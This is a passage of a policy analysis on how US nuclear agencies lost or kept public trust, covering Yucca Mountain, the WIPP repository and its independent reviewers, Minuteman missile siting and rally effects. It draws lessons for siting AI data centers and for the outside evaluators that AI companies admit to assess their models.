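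The panel traced the department's past failures largely to its role in national security. It listed neglect of the environment, secrecy about health and safety, misleading people about the effects of open-air bomb tests, and a poor record of consulting people. It wrote that a "war mentality" had served to justify this behavior. The bomb tests ended 14 years before the Energy Department existed, so the department was being blamed for things its predecessor had done. The panel compared the distrust to an albatross that passes to each new leader.

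The panel also found that bad conduct in one part of the department reduced trust in the others, while good conduct did not increase it. Critics of a waste site in New Mexico pointed to Yucca Mountain, and critics of waste shipments from Colorado pointed to leaking tanks at Hanford. Nobody, including the department's own officials, cited successes at Oak Ridge as a reason to trust the department with commercial waste. This looks like Slovic's asymmetry applied to a whole organization, though the panel relied on conversations with managers and critics and did not measure the effect.

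To measure confidence, the panel commissioned a telephone survey in 1992 of 351 people who dealt with the department, including state and local officials, environmentalists and industry representatives. They were not a sample of the public, and environmental and public interest groups made up 23% of them. Their answers about how their trust had changed over the previous four years cast doubt on the idea that a bad inheritance decides everything:

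| Which of the department's programs the person dealt with | Trust had increased | Trust had decreased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning up the weapons plants | 50% | 20% |
| Commercial nuclear waste, including Yucca Mountain | 38% | 22% |
| Both | 27% | 41% |

The cleanup office had taken on the worst of the weapons program's pollution, yet it had gained the most trust. A likely reason is that the law had given outsiders power over it. In 1984 a federal court rejected the department's claim that its weapons plants were exempt from hazardous waste law. By mid-1992 the department had signed more than 80 agreements with states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), many of which set deadlines and let inspectors in. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, the department backed a bill to preempt Nevada's power to issue environmental permits.

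These answers depend on memory, and only 64 respondents dealt solely with commercial waste. Among those who dealt with both programs, more had lost trust than gained it, perhaps because they had seen more of the department's failures.

The panel thought that new behavior would matter more than a new organization, and it found no persuasive evidence that any particular structure builds trust. The people it surveyed were divided. About 49% agreed that another organization should take over the department's waste and cleanup work, while 42% disagreed, and those with the least confidence in the department were the most in favor of the move. Slovic and colleagues agreed with the panel, calling the department naive for expecting its 1989 reorganization to win back confidence.

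The panel also explained why a nuclear waste agency can't avoid the problem by offering legal guarantees. People can rely on contracts and enforcement when results come quickly and everyone can see them, as when a state checks whether trucks carrying waste follow the agreed route. But the great-great-grandchildren of the people who approved a repository would be the ones to close it, and a slow leak might escape notice until it had done serious harm, so people asked to live beside it have to trust the institution for longer than anyone can check on it.

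Congress overrode Nevada's objection in 2002, but the project stalled after 2010, and Yucca Mountain has never taken any waste.

### The regulator that only regulated

The NRC offers a rough test of whether separating regulation from promotion buys trust. It had the same parent as the Energy Department's nuclear programs, but Congress gave it no industry to promote and no weapons to build. The panel's survey asked the same people about both agencies:

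| Institution | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | "Very little" confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Academy of Sciences | 66% | 4% |
| US military | 52% | 18% |
| NRC | 34% | 28% |
| EPA | 28% | 15% |
| Energy Department field offices | 25% | 29% |
| Energy Department headquarters | 20% | 36% |
| Congress | 18% | 33% |

The NRC did better than the Energy Department, as it should have if separating them worked. But the panel wrote elsewhere in its report that people did not seem to trust the NRC appreciably more than the department. The gap in this survey is real but fairly modest, and nearly twice as many people expressed very little confidence in the NRC as in the EPA, a regulator with no nuclear past. The military's high score shows that people can have confidence in a secretive security institution.

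Nevadans distinguished less between the AEC's two successors. Asked whom they trusted to do what was right about Yucca Mountain, they ranked the Energy Department, the NRC and Congress lowest. Trust in both agencies fell between 1989 and 1991, even though the NRC's task was to refuse a license if the repository was unsafe. Many people who followed the project doubted that the NRC would refuse after the government had spent billions on one site and had no alternative. The AEC had created the same doubt in 1956, when it let a company build the Fermi reactor before settling whether the reactor would be safe to run.

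In March 1979, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was four years old, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. NRC officials gave confusing advice about evacuation and raised unfounded fears of a hydrogen explosion. A commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitudes of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, still influenced how the NRC regulated.

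The Kemeny commission's finding is the best evidence that the NRC inherited the AEC's practices as well as its reputation. Most of the NRC's early staff came from the AEC, and the agency kept the AEC's safety rules and habits. People who distrusted the NRC in 1979 because of the AEC's record therefore had some reason to.

The accident seems to have deepened fears more than it created them. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which, before the accident, people asked to imagine a typical reactor failure described something like the aftermath of a nuclear war. When the researchers repeated the study afterwards, the descriptions were more extreme. But these descriptions are of nuclear power rather than the regulator, so they cannot show how much trust the NRC lost because of the accident. In polls published as late as 2009, most people trusted neither the NRC nor the Energy Department.

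### How much of the distrust was inherited

Researchers have tested only part of the claim that distrust passes to successor agencies. Surveys from 1988 to 1992 clearly show that people distrusted the Energy Department and the NRC, and that those who did tended to fear and oppose the repository, but not where the distrust came from. The researchers don't seem to have asked Nevadans in any of these studies what they had thought of the AEC, or whether that was why they distrusted its successors.

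The researchers and the panel infer the link to the weapons era from the order of events, what critics said and the images people associated with nuclear waste. The inference is reasonable, but the Energy Department also gave people plenty of reasons to distrust it, even if they had never heard of the AEC. It ran the weapons plants itself from 1977 and resisted outside regulation of them until it lost in court. At Hanford in 1992, it appeared to change an agreed construction date without consulting the state.

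The general fall of trust in government also accounts for some of the distrust. The panel acknowledged this, noting that only Congress scored lower than the department among the 14 institutions it asked about. The EPA gives a rough baseline, because the same people rated it in the same survey and it had no part in the weapons program. Of those surveyed, 36% had very little confidence in the Energy Department's headquarters, compared with 15% for the EPA. The 21-point difference is a crude estimate of the distrust specific to the department, as opposed to federal agencies in general. It includes both the distrust the department inherited and the distrust caused by its own actions.

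The 1991 Nevada survey points the same way. It took place just after the American victory in the Gulf War, when President George H. W. Bush was extraordinarily popular. Trust in him over Yucca Mountain had risen strongly, but trust in the Energy Department, which reported to him, had fallen since 1989.

How much distrust the NRC inherited from the AEC is harder to estimate, because the polls from the AEC's last years were about nuclear power rather than the agency. A survey of the same people about the AEC in 1974 and the NRC a few years later, before Three Mile Island, could have shown how much of the NRC's reputation came from its predecessor and how much from its own conduct, but nobody seems to have run one.

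## Security projects that kept or regained trust

The public already doubted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Department when they were created, but some security projects kept or regained trust. Landowners on the Great Plains gave up ground for nuclear missiles with little protest. Most New Mexico residents at first opposed a burial site for nuclear weapons waste, but the state came to accept it. Americans have also trusted their whole government more, for a while, after an attack. Comparing these cases with the failures gives some idea of what protects trust when officials invoke national security.

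### Missiles on the Great Plains

Between 1961 and 1967 the Air Force buried 1,000 Minuteman missiles in pastures across the Great Plains, the historian Gretchen Heefner writes in *The Missile Next Door*. According to HistoryNet's review of her book, ranchers and farmers gave up their land "with little resistance, if any", even though the Soviet Union would aim its own weapons at the silos.

The Soviet threat felt close after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, which came while crews were still digging the silos. The silos also took little land from each owner. By the end of 1963, western South Dakota had 150 missiles spread over 13,500 square miles, or one for every 90 square miles, and ranchers could still graze cattle around the fences. Many towns wanted the missiles, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The Missile Next Door* describes local officials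 writing to plead for them, often from struggling places that needed the jobs and federal money.

Landowners who supported the missiles did not necessarily trust the people who came to install them. Some thought the Army Corps of Engineers had told them too little for them to sign papers letting crews onto their property. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Area Landowners Association*, a group of South Dakota farmers and ranchers organized in the early 1960s to share information and bargain together, believing that this would help the defense effort and protect their own interests. They wanted the country defended but doubted that its agents would treat them fairly, much like people who want America to lead in AI but oppose a data center near their homes. Because the government could take land by eminent domain, an owner who held out could affect the terms but could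 not stop the government from getting the land.

Heefner offers an explanation for the lack of protest that is less flattering to the Air Force, arguing that scattering the missiles in remote places kept the terrible logic of nuclear war out of public view. Publishers Weekly adds that the government and the Air Force controlled the press. No law yet required an environmental study, so landowners knew mostly what officials chose to tell them. Dissent grew later, and when the Air Force proposed the MX shelters in 1979, ranchers in Utah and Nevada were among the opponents. The MX would have taken far more land and water than Minuteman, but its opponents also had studies to read and hearings to attend, which the Minuteman landowners had lacked.

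The Minuteman fields are therefore good evidence that a threat people believe in, together with local money, can win acceptance, but they are weak evidence about trust. Data center builders also can't rely on concealment, because a data center needs power lines, water and often a zoning vote.

### A repository that New Mexico accepted

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is about 2,000 feet underground in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The Energy Department buries equipment and materials from weapons work there that are contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, chiefly plutonium. *WIPP Lessons for State and Local Officials Considering Hosting a Nuclear Waste Repository* (Bowen, Khan and Ponangi, 2025) traces the idea to Joe Gant, a state senator. In 1971 he read about the Atomic Energy Commission's failing effort to bury waste in Kansas and asked his congressman whether the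 waste could go to Carlsbad instead. Carlsbad's potash mines were declining, and people there were used to the risks of mining.

Gant's allies spent about nine months lining up politicians' support before the public heard of the plan. Residents of Albuquerque and Santa Fe saw risk and little benefit. Pollsters in 1978 and 1980 found almost two opponents in the state for every supporter.

Congress authorized the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico in 1979. It limited the plant to defense waste and exempted it from NRC licensing, but told the Energy Department to seek a written agreement with the state. When the talks failed, the department announced that it would go ahead and refused to give the state 45 more days to challenge its environmental study. One official said the department needed nothing more from New Mexico. State Attorney General Jeff Bingaman sued in May 1981, and the department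 settled before trial. It agreed to address the state's health and safety concerns before building or shipping anything, and acknowledged that the state could take it to court.

Ten years later another attorney general, Tom Udall, sued to stop the first shipments, and federal courts blocked them. Congress then passed a law that New Mexico's two senators had written, the *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Land Withdrawal Act* (U.S. Congress, 1992). It put several checks on the department:

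- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify that the site met its radiation standards.
- The department needed a hazardous waste permit from the state.
- The NRC had to approve the shipping containers.
- The plant could take only a fixed volume of waste, and no high-level waste or spent reactor fuel.
- New Mexico would receive $300 million over 15 years, mostly for roads, and a bypass to keep the trucks out of Santa Fe.

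New Mexico never had a formal veto over the Department of Energy's nuclear waste repository, but it could sue, it could withhold a permit, and its two senators were willing to write its demands into law. The department had planned to start placing waste there in 1988, but the first truck didn't arrive until March 1999.

### The reviewer that could publish

In 1978 the state also set up its own group of scientists, the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), to review every technical aspect of the project. The group could examine the department's plans, measure air, water and soil itself, and publish what it found, but it could not halt work or fine anyone.

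The Energy Department paid for the Environmental Evaluation Group's work, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the Southwest Research and Information Center, an Albuquerque organization that led the criticism of the plant, confirms that the department did not choose the group's staff, decide what it studied or approve its reports in advance. The group issued 90 technical reports free of charge and testified regularly to state legislators. The 1981 agreement required the department to help the state pay for "a meaningful independent review". In 1988 Congress moved the group from the state government to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, according to the group's own history.

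*Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, by Neill and Chaturvedi, describes what the reviewers changed. Both worked for the group, Robert Neill as its director, so they had reason to emphasize its influence, but their examples are specific and they admit limits.

In 1981 the group asked the department to deepen a test hole near the planned repository. The drillers hit pressurized salt water, which could carry radioactive material to the surface if someone drilled there in the distant future. The department moved the repository about a mile and a quarter south. Neill and Chaturvedi acknowledge that the brine seems to extend under the new location too, but the rock there is less disturbed.

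The reviewers also opposed a plan to put waste underground for "experiments" before anyone had shown that the site met federal standards. The department proposed 200,000 drums in 1982, but had cut the number to 100 by 1993, when it dropped the idea. A third dispute was over the shipping container, which lacked a second protective layer. For several years the department insisted that adding one would mean smaller loads, more trips and more deaths on the road. It eventually adopted a round, double-walled design that carried 42 drums instead of 36 and cost less to make.

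The group eventually concluded that the plant met the EPA's standards and recommended opening it. *Essential Elements of a State Technical Review and Lessons Unlearned on RAWD* (Neill, 2010) attributes part of the plant's success to the public confidence that this evaluation created. This is plausible, because reviewers who have already made a department move its repository are more believable when they say it is safe.

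### How opinion changed

Support for opening the plant rose from 26% in 1980 to 49% in spring 1998, when 46% were opposed. *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2011) tracked the change through 35 statewide surveys between 1990 and 2001. Acceptance rose as government agencies completed the formal steps of approval, and it rose most when the plant opened. By then a majority wanted it to operate, according to *Debate Over Storage Locations for Nuclear Waste May Be Advanced* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2011).

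People living closest to the plant supported it most. *Public Beliefs, Concerns and Preferences Regarding the Management of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Jenkins-Smith, 2011) estimates support at over 60% within 40 miles and 50% or less beyond 160 miles. Support was also higher along the truck route, where officials had trained and equipped firefighters and police.

The surveys measured acceptance of the plant, not trust in the Energy Department. Acceptance might also have jumped at the opening because people were getting used to something they could no longer prevent, especially once the first trucks arrived without incident. The researchers tested the effect of the approvals without separating the effect of each reviewer, so nobody can say how many people changed their minds because of the EEG.

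The project's national security purpose seems to have helped. Jenkins-Smith told the Society for Risk Analysis that Carlsbad felt a patriotic duty to take military waste, partly because much of it came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory. Neill also thought the public accepts defense work more readily. But the waste already existed, and officials did not need to claim that a rival would win if New Mexico took time to check the site. Despite that purpose, the project ran 11 years late, and the surveys link rising support to the reviews done during the delay.

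### After the reviewer closed

In 2004 the Energy Department stopped funding the EEG. The department said the reason was financial mismanagement by the group, according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*, a news item from an activist website. Critics suspected a different motive. At the time, the department wanted to send highly radioactive sludge to the plant, but the state refused to accept it. The group had also criticized Senator Pete Domenici's proposal to end the state's power to inspect waste containers. Udall, by then in Congress, said the department had "never really liked the EEG or its independence". The timing fits the critics' suspicion but doesn't prove it.

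On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with materials that reacted and heated up. Nobody was in the mine. The Department of Energy estimated that 22 workers above ground received less than 10 millirem each, about the dose from a chest X-ray. A salt truck had caught fire underground nine days earlier. The plant stopped taking waste for about three years. The department's own investigators partly blamed weak oversight by its headquarters.

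Nobody can know whether the EEG would have prevented the rupture. One of its last reports, in September 2003, examined the rules for checking what the drums contained, but the mistake happened at Los Alamos, outside the plant. The EEG's absence made more difference to what the public learned afterwards. In KUNM's *WIPP* (2014), a public radio report from that March, Neill said that officials were not doing enough to inform New Mexicans.

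The state's permit remained in force after the group closed because both state and federal law backed it. New Mexico accused the department of violating the permit, and the department paid $74 million to settle. The state has since renewed the permit, and Carlsbad's leaders still support the plant. But *Insight from Public Surveys Related to Siting of Nuclear Waste Facilities* reports that people across the country became less willing to support new waste sites when researchers told them about the accident, though only 6% had heard of the plant.

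### Rally effects

A rally effect is a sudden rise in support for leaders during an international crisis. John Mueller introduced the idea in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), where he looked for international events that directly involved the United States and its president and were specific, dramatic and sharply focused.

A security crisis can sharply raise a president's approval. Gallup recorded President George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks of September 2001, 86% within days and 90% later that month. It took about two years to fall back to its earlier level. His father's approval reached 89% at the end of the Gulf War in early 1991 and was down to 29% by the summer of 1992. Most crises do not produce gains this large. *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion* (Lian and Oneal, 1993) studied 102 American uses of force between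 1950 and 1984 and found that the average change in approval was zero.

Approval of a president differs from trust in an agency. The president's approval rose during the Gulf War, but Nevadans' trust in the Energy Department still fell. The September 11 attacks raised trust in the federal government, but most of that gain was gone by the summer of 2002.

An AI race lacks most of the features Mueller listed. It has no single dramatic day, it may last for decades, and people disagree about who is ahead. The nearest precedent is Sputnik, which Mueller counted as a rally event, yet President Eisenhower's approval stayed just under 60% through the autumn of 1957. A large attack using a rival's AI could well produce a real rally, and Congress might grant new powers within weeks that would probably outlast the extra trust.

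### Conditions that seem to protect trust

After the Yucca Mountain project stalled, the Obama administration appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future to find another approach to nuclear waste. In *A Consent-Based Approach to Siting and Developing Future Facilities for Nuclear Waste* (2012), the commission attributed the success of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico mainly to a willing host community and a state government that stayed engaged. It added that nobody could have designed the process in advance or could repeat it.

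The commission found clearer rules abroad. In 1992 Sweden's nuclear waste company wrote to all of the country's roughly 290 municipalities asking for volunteers. Two agreed to a study, but both then voted no in referendums, and the company left. It turned to three places that already had nuclear facilities. One opted out and two agreed, though either could still have refused. Before the company chose between them, the two municipalities agreed that the one not chosen would get about three quarters of the compensation, since the other would get the jobs. The Finnish town of Eurajoki at first vetoed a repository and later approved one by 20 council votes to 7. These cases show that a right to refuse need not stop a project. But they were civilian projects in countries with more trusting publics than the United States, so the same right might not work as well in Nevada.

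The American and Nordic cases suggest six conditions. New Mexico had several of them at once, so nobody can measure what each one contributed.

| Condition | Best supporting case | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An overseer separate from the promoter | New Mexico, where the EPA, the state and the EEG all checked the Energy Department | The NRC was separate too, and people trusted it only somewhat more than the department |
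| Outside experts who can see restricted information and publish their findings | The EEG | It reviewed waste and geology, where secrecy matters less than in weapons design |
| Local benefits | Carlsbad and the Minuteman towns | Expected economic gains did little to change Nevadans' views of Yucca Mountain |
| A real power to refuse | Sweden and Finland | New Mexico could delay and bargain but had no veto |
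| An end date or fixed limit | New Mexico's legal cap on the amount and kind of waste | The energy secretary's 90-day emergency orders to power plants had end dates, and he kept renewing them |
| Compensation | New Mexico's road money and the $74 million settlement over the 2014 accidents | Payments to people harmed by nuclear tests came decades late, with no evidence that they restored trust |

Giving reviewers access to a project is not enough to keep public trust if their findings are not published. The Atomic Energy Commission's own safety panel knew about the problems with the Fermi reactor in 1956, but the public learned of them only because a commissioner disclosed them.

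Money also seems to help only after other conditions are in place. Jenkins-Smith asked people in 2010 how they would feel about an underground repository if the host state received several billion dollars a year. Among people who had been neutral, 42% became more supportive and 15% less. Among opponents, 39% became more supportive and 37% less, perhaps because some saw the offer as a bribe or a sign of danger. Adding a laboratory to study safer disposal raised support among 48% of opponents and lowered it among 31%.

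### What people want for data centers

In a May 2026 Rainey Center poll, 48% of respondents said a community should have the main say, through a public vote, in whether it gets a data center. Only 9% said the federal government should. Sixty-six percent supported making developers sign community benefits agreements, contracts that promise local hiring, better infrastructure and payments before construction begins.

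These answers match two of the conditions, a power to refuse and local benefits, but they probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. "The community itself" is an appealing phrase, and the question about agreements mentioned no drawback, such as higher costs or fewer projects. The poll also didn't ask whether people who want an agreement would accept a data center with one in place.

The preference for enforceable promises looks stronger because the center also offered respondents a voluntary option. In March 2026 several large developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power supply their data centers need. When the center asked about the pledge, 61% of respondents wanted Congress to make it binding and 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. New Mexicans had also come to prefer enforceable promises in the 1980s, after the Energy Department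 said it no longer needed their state.

A developer that loses a local vote on a data center can ask another town, because a data center can go wherever there is enough land, power and water. Sweden took 17 years to get from its letter to a chosen site, but it needed suitable rock and a place that would hold the waste for many thousands of years. Companies would still object that local votes are too slow and that too many towns would say no. The race argument makes even the delay of asking another town sound dangerous, which is one reason officials who accept the argument prefer federal decisions.

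### Assessors inside AI companies

Voting on data centers would not help people learn whether the AI models themselves are safe. The government's reviews of models are voluntary or classified, but in late 2026 two leading companies let in outside assessors.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access much like its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

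These arrangements come closest to meeting the condition about outside experts. METR has already used its access to criticize Anthropic, reporting in November 2026 that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on the ground that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but it is also a form of the race argument. Readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see, though unlike people downwind of the Nevada tests, they know that evidence is missing.

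The assessors only partly meet the condition of separation. They work for other organizations, but the companies decide whom to admit and on what terms. Bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. But bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so METR may tell the public more.

None of the assessors can block a model's release, and the agreements offer nothing to people harmed by a model. Support for outside experts is probably broad. Deep Isolation (2026), a company that sells nuclear waste disposal, found that 68% of respondents trusted scientists and engineers to help the government choose a disposal method, while 37% trusted the government to make sound decisions on nuclear energy. But the researchers who surveyed people about waste sites after the WIPP accident concluded that a private authority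 would find it harder to win trust than a public one. In the RAND survey that Sargent and colleagues analyzed, people who cared more about monitoring AI were slightly less likely to want private firms to run it.

The assessors' position may also be less secure than the EEG's was. Congress had written the EEG into federal law, and it still closed when the Energy Department stopped paying for it. Assessors whose access depends on an agreement with the company they assess have less protection if they publish something it would rather keep quiet.
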